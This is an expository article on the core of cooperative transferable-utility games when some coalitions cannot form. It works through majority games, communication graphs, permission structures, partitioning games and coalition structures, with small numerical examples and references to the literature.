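# The core of cooperative games when some coalitions cannot form

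## Cooperative games, the core, and coalitions that cannot form

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve by agreement and how they might divide the proceeds. Unlike non-cooperative game theory, which starts from individual players and the moves open to them, it takes as given how much each possible group can earn and looks for a division of the total that everyone could accept. The best-known solution is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away. Textbooks usually define the core by assuming that any group can break away, but very often some groups cannot, which can change the core.

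### Players, worth and blocking

Suppose three small delivery firms in the same town can save money by pooling their vans. The firms are the players, and the player set is N = {1, 2, 3}. Any non-empty group of players is a coalition, and the group of all players is the grand coalition. A firm by itself saves nothing. Firms 1 and 2 would save 400 euros a day together, firms 1 and 3 would save 300, firms 2 and 3 would save 200, and all three would save 600. The worth v(S) of a coalition S is the total payoff that S can secure by itself and divide among its members as they please, so v({1,2}) = 400 and v(N) = 600.

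A payoff vector x lists what each player gets, and x(S) is the sum over the members of S. Suppose the firms share the 600 as (100, 200, 300). Firms 1 and 2 then get 300 together, but they could save 400 without firm 3. They can leave and take 150 and 250, which makes both better off, so we say the coalition {1,2} blocks the division. No coalition blocks the equal split (200, 200, 200), because it gives every pair 400 and no pair can save more than that.

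A coalition S can block x exactly when x(S) < v(S). If there is a gap, the members can share it equally on top of what they had; if there is none, no way of dividing v(S) leaves every one of them better off. The core is therefore the set of payoff vectors that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

That is one equation and a set of linear inequalities, six for three players and 1,022 for ten. Each inequality sets a minimum for what S receives and, since the total is fixed, a maximum for what everybody else receives. Firms 1 and 2 must get at least 400 of the 600, so firm 3 can get at most 200. By the same reasoning, firm 2 can get at most 300 and firm 1 at most 400. The core of this game is a four-sided region with corners (400, 0, 200), (400, 200, 0), (300, 300, 0) and (100, 300, 200).

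Using a single number v(S) for a coalition's worth requires some assumptions. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives two: players outside S cannot prevent S from earning its worth, and players can transfer payoff one to one through something like money. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that economists of the 1950s thought the assumption about money made cooperative theory nearly useless to them. The core can be defined without it, but the version with money is much easier to compute, and most work on missing coalitions uses it.

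### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than game theory. Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) described traders who make contracts and may drop them to "recontract" with others. Edgeworth defined a settlement as a contract that its parties cannot all agree to change, and a final settlement as one that recontracting within the market also cannot upset. For two traders with two goods, Edgeworth derived the "contract-curve", the points from which any small step that helps one trader hurts the other. Serrano identifies the final settlements with what is now called the core.

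The modern version took shape at Princeton in the early 1950s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed stable sets as the solution to cooperative games. A stable set is a set of payoff vectors in which no vector dominates another and every vector outside the set is dominated by one inside it. One vector dominates another if some coalition prefers it and can secure its own part of it. Donald Gillies studied stable sets and their intersection in his 1953 thesis. Shubik, a graduate student at Princeton at the time, believes that Lloyd Shapley named the set of undominated vectors the core. According to Shapley, the idea of treating this set as a solution in its own right came up in conversation, when Shubik remarked that it was essentially already in Edgeworth.

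Scholars still disagree about who deserves credit for the core. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the core and that Gillies first defined it explicitly. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds its first appearance both in Gillies's thesis and in a note that Shapley wrote in 1952. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, holds that Shapley, not Gillies, first defined the core solution, in 1955. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the set was written down before anyone proposed it as a solution in its own right. Shubik recalled that the group came to understand the core as a separate concept only "sometime between 1952 and 1959".

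Edgeworth stated an assumption that later definitions tend to leave implicit. Communication in the market is free, as if the traders stood at one point or were "connected by telephones", and in a perfect market anyone may recontract with anyone else without asking a third party. Edgeworth called the free communication "an ideal supposition". Serrano likewise recommends the core as a prediction for settings of "unfettered coalitional interaction", but most settings restrict that interaction in some way.

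### Three players and a majority

A very small game is enough to see what they do. Three players can share a prize of 1 if at least two of them agree on the division. Each player alone is worth 0, every pair is worth 1, and all three together are worth 1. Serrano uses this game to show that a core can be empty. The pairs require

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each player appears in two of the three inequalities, so adding them up gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. But the three payoffs sum to 1, and 2 is not at least 3. No payoff vector meets all the demands. (Adding up inequalities with suitable weights is in fact the general test for an empty core.)

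Starting from an equal split, players 1 and 2 leave and take a half each. Player 3, left with nothing, offers player 1 three quarters, and player 1 accepts. Player 2 now has nothing and player 3 has a quarter, so player 2 offers player 3 a half. This can go on forever, because in any division some pair has less than 1 between them.

Now suppose the pair {1,3} cannot form. Players 1 and 3 can each deal with player 2, and all three can deal together, but 1 and 3 cannot make an agreement without player 2. The worths are unchanged, but the core no longer requires x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1. Since x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and the payoffs sum to 1, player 3 gets at most 0. Player 3 can get 0 alone, so x₃ = 0. Similarly, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 implies x₁ = 0. The core therefore contains only the payoff vector (0, 1, 0).

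Removing the pair {1,3} thus turns a game with no stable division into a game with exactly one, which gives the whole prize to player 2, the player in the middle. Player 2 can win with either player 1 or player 3, who both need player 2 to win. *The Core*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, has nearly the same game, except that the third pair can still form and is worth 0 instead of 1. The player who belongs to both winning pairs again gets everything. The notes define a veto player as one who belongs to every winning coalition, and state a theorem for games in which every coalition is worth either 1 or 0: the core is non-empty exactly when there is a veto player. The majority game has no veto player, but player 2 becomes one when {1,3} cannot form.

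Giving the pair {1, 3} a worth of 0 has the same effect here as declaring it unable to form, but only because players 1 and 3 can each stand alone at 0. The inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0 already imply x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0, so the pair's inequality adds no constraint. In games where single players cannot stand alone, the two treatments can produce different cores.

### Why some coalitions cannot form

The simplest reason a coalition cannot form is that its members are not in contact with one another. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, lecture slides from the University of Leipzig, gives an example in which the owner of a left glove and the owner of a right glove can sell the pair for 1 but can only reach each other through an agent. If every coalition could form, the two owners would claim the whole 1 between them, and the core would leave the agent with nothing. When the owners cannot deal directly,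 only the coalition of all three earns anything, so every division of the 1 into non-negative shares is in the core, including those that give the agent nothing or everything. Myerson's *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977) introduced graphs to model such cases. Players are points, lines join those who can deal with one another, and a coalition can form if lines among its own members connect them all.

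A chain of command also limits which coalitions can form. The survey *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (Grabisch, 2009) describes permission structures, in which players need the consent of all their superiors to act. This violates Edgeworth's condition that nobody needs a third party's consent. For example, if a director supervises a manager who supervises a clerk, the director can act alone or with the manager, but the clerk can act only with both. Only three of the seven nonempty coalitions can therefore form.

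In other cases the players could easily talk, but a rule stops them from forming a coalition. Two cement makers may each sign a supply contract with a builder, but antitrust law, such as the Sherman Act in the United States, makes it illegal for the two makers to fix their prices together. This is the majority example with the makers as players 1 and 3. Here "cannot form" is an idealisation, since secret cartels exist. The example also assumes that all three can sign a contract together, but a court might object to a contract that includes both makers, even if the builder signs it too.

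Political parties may refuse to work together even when no law prevents it. Grabisch gives the example of left and right parties, which in general cannot form an alliance. In a parliament with a left, a centre and a right party, any two of which have a majority, every possible government then includes the centre. By the calculation above, the centre should take the entire prize. Real centre parties rarely get every ministry, which limits how far the core can be trusted as a forecast. The core gives the result of left and right undercutting each other until neither gets anything, and it doesn't allow for a centre party that would prefer a contented partner.

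Lastly, players can bind themselves by agreement. Two states might sign a treaty under which the first may join a coalition only if the second also joins. This rules out every coalition that contains the first state but not the second. Formally, the restriction is the same as in a two-member chain of command, although neither state gives the other orders.

A coalition that can form is called feasible, and the feasible family F is the set of all feasible coalitions. In *Cores of games with restricted cooperation*, Faigle (1989) studied the core of games in which F need not contain every group of players.

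### What a missing coalition changes

A coalition that cannot form removes one inequality from the definition of the core. Any payoff vector that satisfied all the original inequalities still satisfies the remaining ones, so if v(N) stays the same, the core either grows or does not change. If firm 1 in the delivery example could no longer operate alone, the requirement x₁ ≥ 0 would disappear, but the core would not change, because the upper limits on the other two firms' payoffs already guarantee firm 1 at least 100.

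The condition on v(N) matters because whatever keeps two players apart may also lower the worth of the grand coalition. Suppose the rift between players 1 and 3 in the majority game lowers it from 1 to 0.9. Players 1 and 2 can still get 1 by themselves, which is more than the grand coalition has to share, so the core is empty again.

Dropping a coalition can also change how much a player can receive. Ruling out the pair {1,2} among the delivery firms removes the ceiling of 200 on firm 3's share. Every division that was stable remains stable, and (0, 0, 600), where firm 3 keeps all the savings, becomes stable too. Firm 3 need not end up with more, because the core only identifies which divisions are stable, and the old ones are still among them. In the majority game, no division was stable before the coalition was dropped, and player 2 gains in every division that is stable afterward.

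The core can be defined in more than one way when some coalitions cannot form. The obvious way is to drop the inequalities for the missing coalitions, but one might prefer to let the members of an infeasible coalition count what they could earn in smaller feasible groups. The grand coalition may also fail to form. Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, worked out the core, along with five other solutions, for players who are already divided into separate groups.

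Another question is when a stable division exists. Ruling out one pair was enough to create one in the majority game. We would like a test for whether a given game has a stable division that works with any family of feasible coalitions. We would also like to know which families guarantee a stable division whatever the coalitions' worths, perhaps under some mild condition on the worths.

When every coalition is feasible, a non-empty core is always bounded. Grabisch notes that when some coalitions are missing, the core need not be bounded and need not even have a corner. The majority game can have an unbounded core, for example, if a treaty binds player 1 to join a coalition only if player 2 does. This rules out the coalitions {1} and {1,3}. The remaining inequalities are x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, and with a total of 1 their solutions are the vectors (−t, 1 + t, 0) for every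 t ≥ 0. Player 1's payoff has no lower limit because player 1 cannot leave alone.

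## How the core is defined when some coalitions cannot form

If law or distance prevents a coalition from forming, its worth has no obvious meaning. Some game theorists leave the coalition out of the definition of the core. Others assign it a worth, either the highest total its members could reach in smaller groups that can form or the sum of the worths of the largest such groups inside it. In many applications all three approaches give the same core, and two short proofs show when they do.

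### Three treatments of a missing coalition

Faigle (1989) left missing coalitions out. Only the coalitions in the feasible family F have a worth, and the core is the set of payoff vectors x with

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S in F.

*TU-games with utilities* (2024) uses the same definition and requires N to be feasible, since otherwise there is no v(N) to divide. Aumann and Dreze suggested an equivalent approach in 1974. They kept every coalition in the game but assigned a worth of minus infinity to any coalition that the law forbids. Every payoff vector satisfies x(S) ≥ −∞, so forbidden coalitions do not restrict the core.

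Kaneko and Wooders (1982), in *Cores of Partitioning Games*, gave missing coalitions a finite worth instead. The members of a missing coalition S can still split up into feasible groups, and the partitioning game assigns S the best total they can reach that way:

p(S) = the largest value of v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ) over all splits of S into feasible coalitions T₁, …, Tₖ.

Suppose four players can work alone or in certain pairs. Players 1 and 2 earn 5 together, 2 and 3 earn 6, 3 and 4 earn 4, and anyone alone earns nothing. The coalition {1,2,3} cannot form, but p({1,2,3}) = 6, because player 2 can work in only one pair and the pair with player 3 earns more. For all four players, p(N) = 9, from the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}. Kaneko and Wooders assumed that every single-player coalition is feasible, so every coalition can split into feasible parts. Faigle's version does not assume this, so p(S) exists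 only if S can split into feasible parts.

Myerson's restricted game (1977) starts from a game in which every coalition S has a worth v(S) and adds a graph of who can deal with whom. If the graph splits a coalition into separate pieces, its worth r(S) in the restricted game is the sum of the pieces' worths. For example, if the links are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, the coalition {1,2,4} splits into {1,2} and {4}, so r({1,2,4}) = v({1,2}) + v({4}). As Grabisch recounts, later writers used the same formula for families of feasible coalitions that do not come from graphs. They defined r(S) as the sum of v(T) over the maximal feasible coalitions T inside S, meaning those not contained in any larger feasible coalition inside S.

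The partitioning game and the restricted game can assign different values even to a feasible coalition S. If the members of S would earn more by splitting up than by staying together, p(S) is greater than v(S), while r(S) equals v(S).

### When the treatments agree

The core equals the core of the partitioning game whenever p(N) = v(N), that is, whenever the players cannot beat v(N) by splitting up. To see this, take any x in the core and any coalition S that can split into feasible parts, and let T₁, …, Tₖ be its most profitable split. Each part gets at least its worth, so

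x(S) = x(T₁) + … + x(Tₖ) ≥ v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ) = p(S),

and x satisfies every inequality of the partitioning game. Conversely, a feasible coalition T counts as a split of itself, so p(T) ≥ v(T), and any x with x(T) ≥ p(T) also has x(T) ≥ v(T). Both cores divide the same total because p(N) = v(N). The argument works for any family F that contains N.

If p(N) is larger than v(N), the core is empty. Some split of N earns more than v(N), so any division of v(N) gives at least one part less than its worth. The partitioning game can still have a non-empty core. Aumann and Dreze describe two farmers who merge their farms, share the proceeds, and then both work with less care. Suppose each earns 1 alone and the merged farm earns 1.5. No division of 1.5 gives both farmers at least 1. In the partitioning game N is worth 2 and the core is (1, 1), which the farmers reach by not merging. The partitioning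 game therefore suits players who are free to split up, while Faigle's definition suits players who have to reach a single agreement or none.

The core of the restricted game is the same as the core defined by the feasible coalitions alone, whatever the worths, if every single player is feasible and the union of any two feasible coalitions that share a member is also feasible. The connected coalitions of a graph meet this condition, since two connected coalitions with a common member are connected through that member. For any coalition S, the maximal feasible coalitions inside S do not overlap, because the union of two overlapping ones would be a larger feasible coalition inside S. Together they cover S, because every member is feasible alone. They therefore split S into parts, and adding up their inequalities gives x(S) ≥ r(S), as in the proof above. If S is feasible, it is its own only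 part, so r(S) = v(S), and the restricted game keeps all the original inequalities.

In a superadditive game on a graph, p and r are the same function. If a connected coalition splits into several connected parts, at least two of the parts have a link between them. Merging those two gives a connected coalition that earns at least as much as they did apart, so repeated merging restores the whole coalition without lowering the total. The best split of a coalition is therefore into its largest connected pieces.

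Each half of the condition on the family is necessary. Suppose a contractor, player 2, has time for one job worth 1, and players 1 and 3 both want it done. Players 1, 2 and 3 can only reach an agreement together if a lawyer, player 4, is present. The feasible coalitions are the single players, worth 0 each, and {1,2}, {2,3} and N, worth 1 each. The core is the single vector (0, 1, 0, 0), by the same reasoning as in the majority game with a missing pair. But the largest feasible coalitions inside {1,2,3} are {1,2} and {2,3}, which overlap, so r({1,2,3}) = 2. The formula counts the contractor's one job twice, and the core of the restricted game is empty. The partitioning game counts the job once, and its core is again (0, 1, 0, 0).

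When a single-player coalition is infeasible, the restricted game can have a smaller core than the original game. Suppose there are two players, and the feasible coalitions are {1} and N, both worth 0. The core requires x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, so it contains every vector (t, −t) with t ≥ 0. The restricted game also assigns a worth to {2}. Since {2} contains no feasible coalition, r({2}) is an empty sum, which equals 0. This adds the inequality x₂ ≥ 0 and leaves only (0, 0) in the core.

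The right answer depends on what player 2 can do. A subsidiary that cannot leave its group without the parent company's consent may well have to accept a loss, and (t, −t) describes its position. If player 2 can stay at home and earn nothing, then {2} is feasible with a worth of 0 and belongs in F. Using the restricted game assumes the second case, whether or not it fits. The difference disappears if payoffs cannot be negative and overlapping feasible coalitions have feasible unions, since Grabisch shows that the two cores then contain the same non-negative vectors. With non-negative payoffs, the largest feasible parts of S get at least their worths and its other members get at least 0, so S gets at least r(S).

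### When the grand coalition cannot form

If the graph is disconnected, the players have no joint v(N) to share. Usually each component, meaning a maximal connected group C, divides its own worth instead. A payoff vector is then in the core if x(C) = v(C) for every component C and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every connected coalition S. This is again the core of the restricted game, because payoffs there sum to the components' total worth and each component gets at least its own worth, so none can get more.

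Aumann and Dreze's core for a coalition structure looks similar but allows more blocking. A coalition structure is a partition of the players into blocks. Each block B divides its own worth, so x(B) = v(B), but any coalition may object, even one with members from several blocks. Aumann and Dreze picture the players going to lunch in separate groups. The people at each table bargain over their own division, taking into account what they could earn with people at other tables.

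Their example shows that players outside a group can affect its core. Four voters have weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, and a coalition with a total weight of at least 3 wins a prize of 1. Player 1 is alone, and players 2, 3 and 4 form a group. If only that group existed, the core would give player 4 everything, because players 2 and 3 cannot win without player 4. But players 1, 2 and 3 together also have weight 3, and since player 1 gets nothing, they block unless x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Players 1 and 4 block unless x₄ ≥ 1. Meeting both conditions would take at least 2, and the group has only 1 to share, so the core is empty.

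Another of their examples concerns universities that each employ at most one game theorist, where the theorists are perfect substitutes. Suppose a theorist is worth 10 to university A and 6 to university B, which have one each, and would be worth 4 to university C, which has none. If A's theorist earned more than B's, A could hire B's theorist at a salary that left both A and that theorist better off, and vice versa. So both theorists earn the same salary. It is at most 6, or B would lose money, and at least 4, or C would make an offer. If the cross-cutting coalitions could not form, so that no theorist could change jobs, the only remaining limits would be that A's theorist earns between 0 and 10 and B's between 0 and 6.

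This raises the question of why players would form blocks and still be free to deal across them. Aumann and Dreze rejected the usual explanations, such as poor communication and antitrust law. A barrier that stops two groups from merging should also stop their members from jointly blocking an outcome, so it should be modeled as a limit on which coalitions can form. They proposed that blocks form for reasons that the players deliberately keep out of the bargaining. For example, professors may stay in their own country because they like living there, and still mention foreign salaries when they negotiate their pay.

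The partitioning game does not require a block structure as an input, because its core determines the blocks. Let B₁, …, Bₖ be a most profitable split of N into feasible coalitions, so that v(B₁) + … + v(Bₖ) = p(N). A payoff vector in the core of the partitioning game gives each block at least its worth. Since the payoffs add up to p(N), which is the sum of the blocks' worths, every block gets exactly its worth and no money passes between blocks.

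In the example of the four workers, the best split is {1,2} and {3,4}, so x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₃ + x₄ = 4 throughout the core. The pair {2,3} never forms, but it still matters because players 2 and 3 must get at least 6 between them. Player 2 can get at most 5, so player 3 gets at least 1, and by the same reasoning player 2 gets at least 2. The threat to work together raises the least that players 2 and 3 can each get and lowers the most that their partners can get.

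Aumann and Dreze proved the corresponding result for coalition structures when every coalition can form. If the core for a structure is non-empty, it equals the core of the partitioning game, which they called the superadditive cover. All the most profitable structures therefore have the same core, and any less profitable structure has an empty core. This makes the core less useful for the professors who stay at home, because if they could produce more abroad, the division into countries is not the most profitable structure and no payoff vector is stable. For that case Aumann and Dreze used the nucleolus, the payoff vector that minimizes the largest shortfall v(S) − x(S), then the next largest, and so on.

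### Coalitions whose absence changes nothing

Many coalitions can be dropped without changing the core. Suppose a feasible coalition S can split into smaller feasible coalitions that together earn at least v(S). The inequalities for those parts imply x(S) ≥ v(S), so the inequality for S is redundant. All redundant coalitions can be dropped at once, because any part that is itself redundant splits into smaller parts, and this process must stop, at the latest with single players. A coalition that earns more than any such split is called essential. Huberman (1978), in *The Nucleolus and the Essential Coalitions*, credits Gillies with the proof that the core depends only on what Gillies called vital coalitions, all of which are essential. Huberman added that the essential coalitions also determine the nucleolus when the core is not empty.

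A market with buyers and sellers is the standard example. Each seller has one house, each buyer wants one, and a seller and a buyer who trade share the gain. Suppose the gain from trade is 6 for seller A and buyer C, 4 for A and buyer D, 5 for seller B and C, and 2 for B and D. A larger group can do no better than pair off its members, so only single players and buyer-seller pairs are essential. The best pairing is A with D and B with C, for a total of 9. One core vector gives A 2, B 1, C 4 and D 2, so each trading pair shares its own gain. With ten sellers and ten buyers, only 120 of the 1,048,575 coalitions determine the core. Kaneko and Wooders presented partitioning games as a generalisation of this model that replaces the pairs with an arbitrary list of groups.

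The two sellers can earn nothing without a buyer, so banning coalitions of sellers does not change the core of this market. This is odd from the standpoint of antitrust law. Sellers form a cartel to hold out for higher prices from buyers, not to trade with each other, and the core does not account for that kind of pressure.

*Matroid Packing Games* (2026) applies the same reduction to games in which a coalition earns 1 for every complete set of components it can assemble, using each component at most once. For example, each player may own one link of a network, with a complete set being a spanning tree, a group of links that connects all the points without forming a loop. The essential coalitions are the single links and the spanning trees. A network with four points and a link between every two of them has 6 links and 16 spanning trees, so 22 of the 63 coalitions are enough to find the core.

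Whether a coalition's inequality is redundant depends on which other coalitions can form. If the pair {1,3} is worth 0 in the three-player majority game, its inequality is redundant only while players 1 and 3 can each act alone. If player 1 cannot act alone, the core is still (0, 1, 0) with the pair's inequality, but without it the core is unbounded, as in the treaty example. So a lawmaker who bans several coalitions cannot tell whether the core will change by checking each one separately against the original game.

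### Small coalitions in very large markets

Three short papers in the journal *Econometrica* in 1972 showed that almost every coalition is dispensable in some exchange economies with a continuum of traders, where each trader is as negligible as a single point on a line. A coalition's size is its share of the population. A coalition blocks an allocation of goods if its members can all become better off by redistributing what they own among themselves.

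Schmeidler (1972), in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, proved that an allocation is in the core if no small coalition blocks it. Evren and Hüsseinov (2008), in *Theorems on the core of an economy with infinitely many commodities*, state more precisely that if a coalition can block by some redistribution, then it contains a coalition of every smaller positive size that can block by the same redistribution.

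Suppose a coalition of 40% of all traders can block, and half its members own wheat and half own wine. A group made up of one in forty of its wheat owners and one in forty of its wine owners contains 1% of all traders. This group owns the two goods in the same proportions as the large coalition, so each of its members can have the same bundle as in the large coalition.

With many goods and no two traders alike, it is less clear that such a miniature exists, and Schmeidler's proof uses a theorem by Lyapunov. Each subgroup of the blocking coalition has a list of how much of each good it would need beyond what it owns, followed by the subgroup's size. When there are finitely many goods and each trader is negligibly small, Lyapunov's theorem implies that the set of these lists is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The full coalition has the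 list (0, …, 0, s) and the empty group has (0, …, 0, 0), so for every c between 0 and s, some subgroup has the list (0, …, 0, c). That subgroup can carry out the redistribution without any goods from outside.

Birgit Grodal proved that the small blocking coalition can consist of groups of nearly identical traders, with no more groups than there are goods. Karl Vind proved that, under a condition which ensures that traders are never fully satisfied, an allocation outside the core is blocked by some coalition of any given size. *Fuzzy Core Equivalence in Large Economies* (2021) defines an ε-core, which allows only coalitions of size exactly ε to block. By these results, the ε-core is the same as the core, whether ε is 1% or 90%.

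The results therefore apply even if half a population could never organise a walkout, because a group of any size, however small, is enough. They depend on the continuum, though. In the housing market, the smallest group that can trade is one seller and one buyer, and that pair cannot be scaled down to a fortieth of its size. The results also cover only limits on the size of coalitions, not limits on who may join. If wheat owners and wine owners cannot deal with each other, no small coalition can replace the missing ones.

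Public goods are a harder case because a small group usually cannot afford a project such as a bridge. *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods* (2025) extends the results of Schmeidler and Vind to a class of economies with public projects, in which identical traders receive identical bundles. In that model, a coalition pays only a share of a project's cost, set by a rule that depends on who its members are. The conclusion would be much less plausible if a coalition had to pay the full cost.

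### Properties that only the core has

The core can also be defined as the only solution that has every property on a given list. A solution here is a rule that assigns a set of payoff vectors to every game. Bezalel Peleg found such a list in the 1980s for games with a non-empty core in which every coalition can form. The rule must always select at least one vector, and every vector it selects must give each player at least what that player can earn alone. If it selects x in one game and y in another game with the same players, it must select x + y in the sum of the two games. The last property applies when the rule selects x and some players then take their payoffs and leave. A group of the remaining players can still work with any of the departed, provided it pays them their payoffs in x. In the smaller game that results, the rule must select the remaining players' part of x.

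The majority game without the pair {1,3} illustrates this last property. Its core is (0, 1, 0). If player 2 leaves with 1, players 1 and 3 have 0 left to share. Either of them can win the prize of 1 by hiring player 2 back for 1, for a net gain of 0, so (0, 0) is stable between them. If player 2 instead leaves with a third, as in the equal split, players 1 and 3 have two thirds to share. Either of them can now make a net gain of two thirds by hiring player 2 back, so no division between them is stable.

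Pulido and Sánchez-Soriano (2006), in *Characterization of the core in games with restricted cooperation*, extended Peleg's theorem to feasible families that meet certain structural conditions. Some conditions would be necessary because a player who is not feasible alone has no worth to compare a payoff with, and because the smaller game has its own feasible family, which may be of a different kind from the original. Suppose three players can deal only through a fourth, so that the graph is a star, which has no loops. When the fourth player leaves, any two of the others can still cooperate by hiring that player back, so the graph becomes a triangle. A theorem that held only for graphs without loops therefore could not use the property.

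*Axiomatizing core extensions* (2012) uses generalised versions of Peleg's properties to characterise the C-core, in which players are free to split up and share the highest total that any partition of N can earn. When every coalition is feasible, the C-core is the core of the partitioning game.

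## Models of which coalitions can form

The restricted game has the same core as the original if overlapping feasible coalitions can merge and every player can act alone. Later results need other properties, for example that the players shared by two feasible coalitions can also act together, or that a coalition can grow by one player at a time. Which of these properties hold depends on why some groups cannot form. In every model below, the grand coalition and the empty set count as feasible. Because the empty set is feasible, two coalitions with no common member always satisfy the condition on shared players.

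### Players who need contact

In Myerson's model, a coalition is feasible if links among its own members connect them all. Suppose four players form a line with the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Ten of the 15 coalitions are then feasible: the four single players, {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and N. If the only links instead join player 1 to each of the others, the graph is a star, and the feasible coalitions are the four single players and the seven larger coalitions that include player 1. Adding the link 4–1 to the line makes a cycle, in which only {1,3} and {2,4} cannot form.

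*Games with Limited Communication Structure* (Talman and Yamamoto, 2007) gives an example with three players in a line. Coalition {1,2} is worth 0.8, {2,3} is worth 0.9, all three together are worth 1, and single players are worth 0. In the core, player 3 gets at most 0.2 and player 1 at most 0.1, so player 2, who connects them, gets at least 0.7.

Lines and stars are both trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. A tree has only one path between any two players. If two players both belong to the connected coalitions S and T, the path between them lies inside both coalitions, so the common members of S and T can act together. This can fail in a cycle, which has two paths between any two players. In the four-player cycle, {1,2,3} and {1,3,4} are both connected, but their common members, 1 and 3, are linked only through 2 or 4. Algaba and van den Brink (2021), in *Networks, Communication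 and Hierarchy*, report that common members can always act together exactly when the graph is cycle-complete, meaning that all the players on any cycle are directly linked to one another. Every superadditive game on a tree also has a stable payoff, which is not true of cycles.

Algaba and van den Brink also describe a supply chain with a cycle. A factory can ship through either of two distributors to a wholesaler, who delivers to a retailer. A connected coalition earns 1 if it includes the factory and the retailer, and 0 otherwise. If either distributor leaves, the other four players can still earn 1, so both distributors get nothing in the core. The factory, wholesaler and retailer can share the 1 in any way. The Myerson value, which averages what each player adds to the restricted game over all orders of arrival, gives each distributor a twentieth, so it lies outside the core.

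Sometimes two people cannot make even a preliminary agreement without a third. Algaba and van den Brink give the example of a homeowner, player 1, who has signed a contract to sell only through an estate agent, player 2. Players 3 and 4 are possible buyers. The coalitions that can make a sale are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and N. No graph produces this list, because a connected group of three always contains a connected pair. Myerson's conference structures of 1980 cover such cases by replacing links with conferences of two or more players. A coalition can form if overlapping conferences within it join all its members. Grabisch treats conference structures as equivalent to hypergraphs, which are graphs whose links may join more than two points.

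Two feasible coalitions that share a member can still merge, since the shared member connects their conferences, but their common members may be unable to act on their own. In the example, the two sales coalitions share the owner and the agent, who cannot sell a house without a buyer. Listing the supports of such a family is enough to describe it. The supports are the feasible coalitions that are not unions of two smaller, overlapping feasible coalitions. In a graph they are the single players and the links, and in the house sale they are {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}.

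### Players in a ranking

Suppose the players have a natural order, for example by income or along a left–right political scale. A coalition is consecutive if it includes everyone who ranks between any two of its members. Greenberg and Weber (1986), in *Strong Tiebout equilibrium under restricted preferences domain*, used this idea to study how people sort themselves into communities that provide their own public services. The title refers to the economist Tiebout, who had suggested that people choose a town for its taxes and services.

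With four players, the consecutive coalitions are the ten connected coalitions of the line 1–2–3–4. With ten players, 55 of the 1,023 nonempty coalitions are consecutive. Each player can act alone, and if two consecutive coalitions overlap, their union and their intersection can also form. Since a line is a tree, every superadditive game on consecutive coalitions has a stable payoff.

The reason for the restriction is different, though. In a graph, players 1 and 3 cannot reach each other without player 2. In a ranking, they may live next to each other, but a tax rate that suits both of them would probably suit player 2 as well, and one more taxpayer makes the school cheaper for everybody. The coalition {1,3} can therefore be left out even if it could form, as long as it gains nothing that a consecutive coalition could not also gain. This condition fails if player 2 is expensive to serve,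 and then leaving {1,3} out of the family can make an unstable payoff look stable.

### Pairs and small groups

In the housing market with sellers A and B and buyers C and D, the feasible coalitions are the four single players, the pairs {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C} and {B,D}, and the grand coalition N, which earns the highest total that pairing sellers with buyers can achieve. Two different pairs share at most one player, and single players are feasible, so the intersection of overlapping coalitions is always feasible. The union of two overlapping pairs is not feasible. For example, seller A can trade with C or with D, but {A,C,D} cannot form.

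The restricted game would therefore count A's house twice, just as it counted the contractor's one job twice. A graph linking every buyer to every seller would be a different model, because {A,C,D} would then be feasible.

The restriction may instead be a limit on size. If rooms have two beds, any two of four students can share, so the feasible coalitions are the six pairs, the four single players and N. More generally, one can allow all coalitions of up to k players. Any part of a coalition within the limit is also within it, so the common members of two feasible coalitions can always form a coalition, but the union may be too large.

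Every two-sided market of this kind has a stable payoff, while some rooming problems have none. In a group of three students, every pair can share a room, so the same competition among pairs that emptied the core of the majority game can arise. It cannot arise among three traders, because at least two of them are on the same side and cannot pair up. *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games* (Le Breton, Owen and Weber, 1992) treats buyer–seller pairs and communication graphs as examples of one larger class of families of coalitions, although overlapping coalitions can merge in a communication graph but not in a market of buyer–seller pairs.

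### Hierarchies

Hierarchies can restrict coalitions in two opposite ways. Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, studied games in which a player can take part only if all their subordinates do. For example, a surgeon cannot operate without an anaesthetist and a nurse, but they can do other work without the surgeon. In a permission structure, a player instead needs the consent of superiors.

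Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, illustrate permission with a sale. A seller values an object at 10 dollars, one buyer values it at 20 and a second buyer at 30. If every coalition can form, the core gives the seller between 20 and 30 dollars, the second buyer the rest of the 30 and the first buyer nothing. If the first buyer owns the object and the seller only has the right to use it, the seller needs the first buyer's consent and can act neither alone nor with the second buyer. The second buyer still gets between 0 and 10 dollars, but the core now allows any division of the rest between the seller and the first buyer, who may take all of it. Gilles and colleagues found that the first buyer's Shapley value, the average of what a player adds over all orders of arrival, rises from about 1.67 to 13.33 dollars.

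For a slightly larger example, suppose a director, player 1, supervises two managers, 2 and 3, who both supervise a clerk, player 4. The feasible coalitions depend on the rule:

- If a player needs the consent of every superior, they are {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} and N.
- If one direct superior's consent is enough, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4} are also feasible.
- If all subordinates must be present, they are {4}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {2,3,4} and N.

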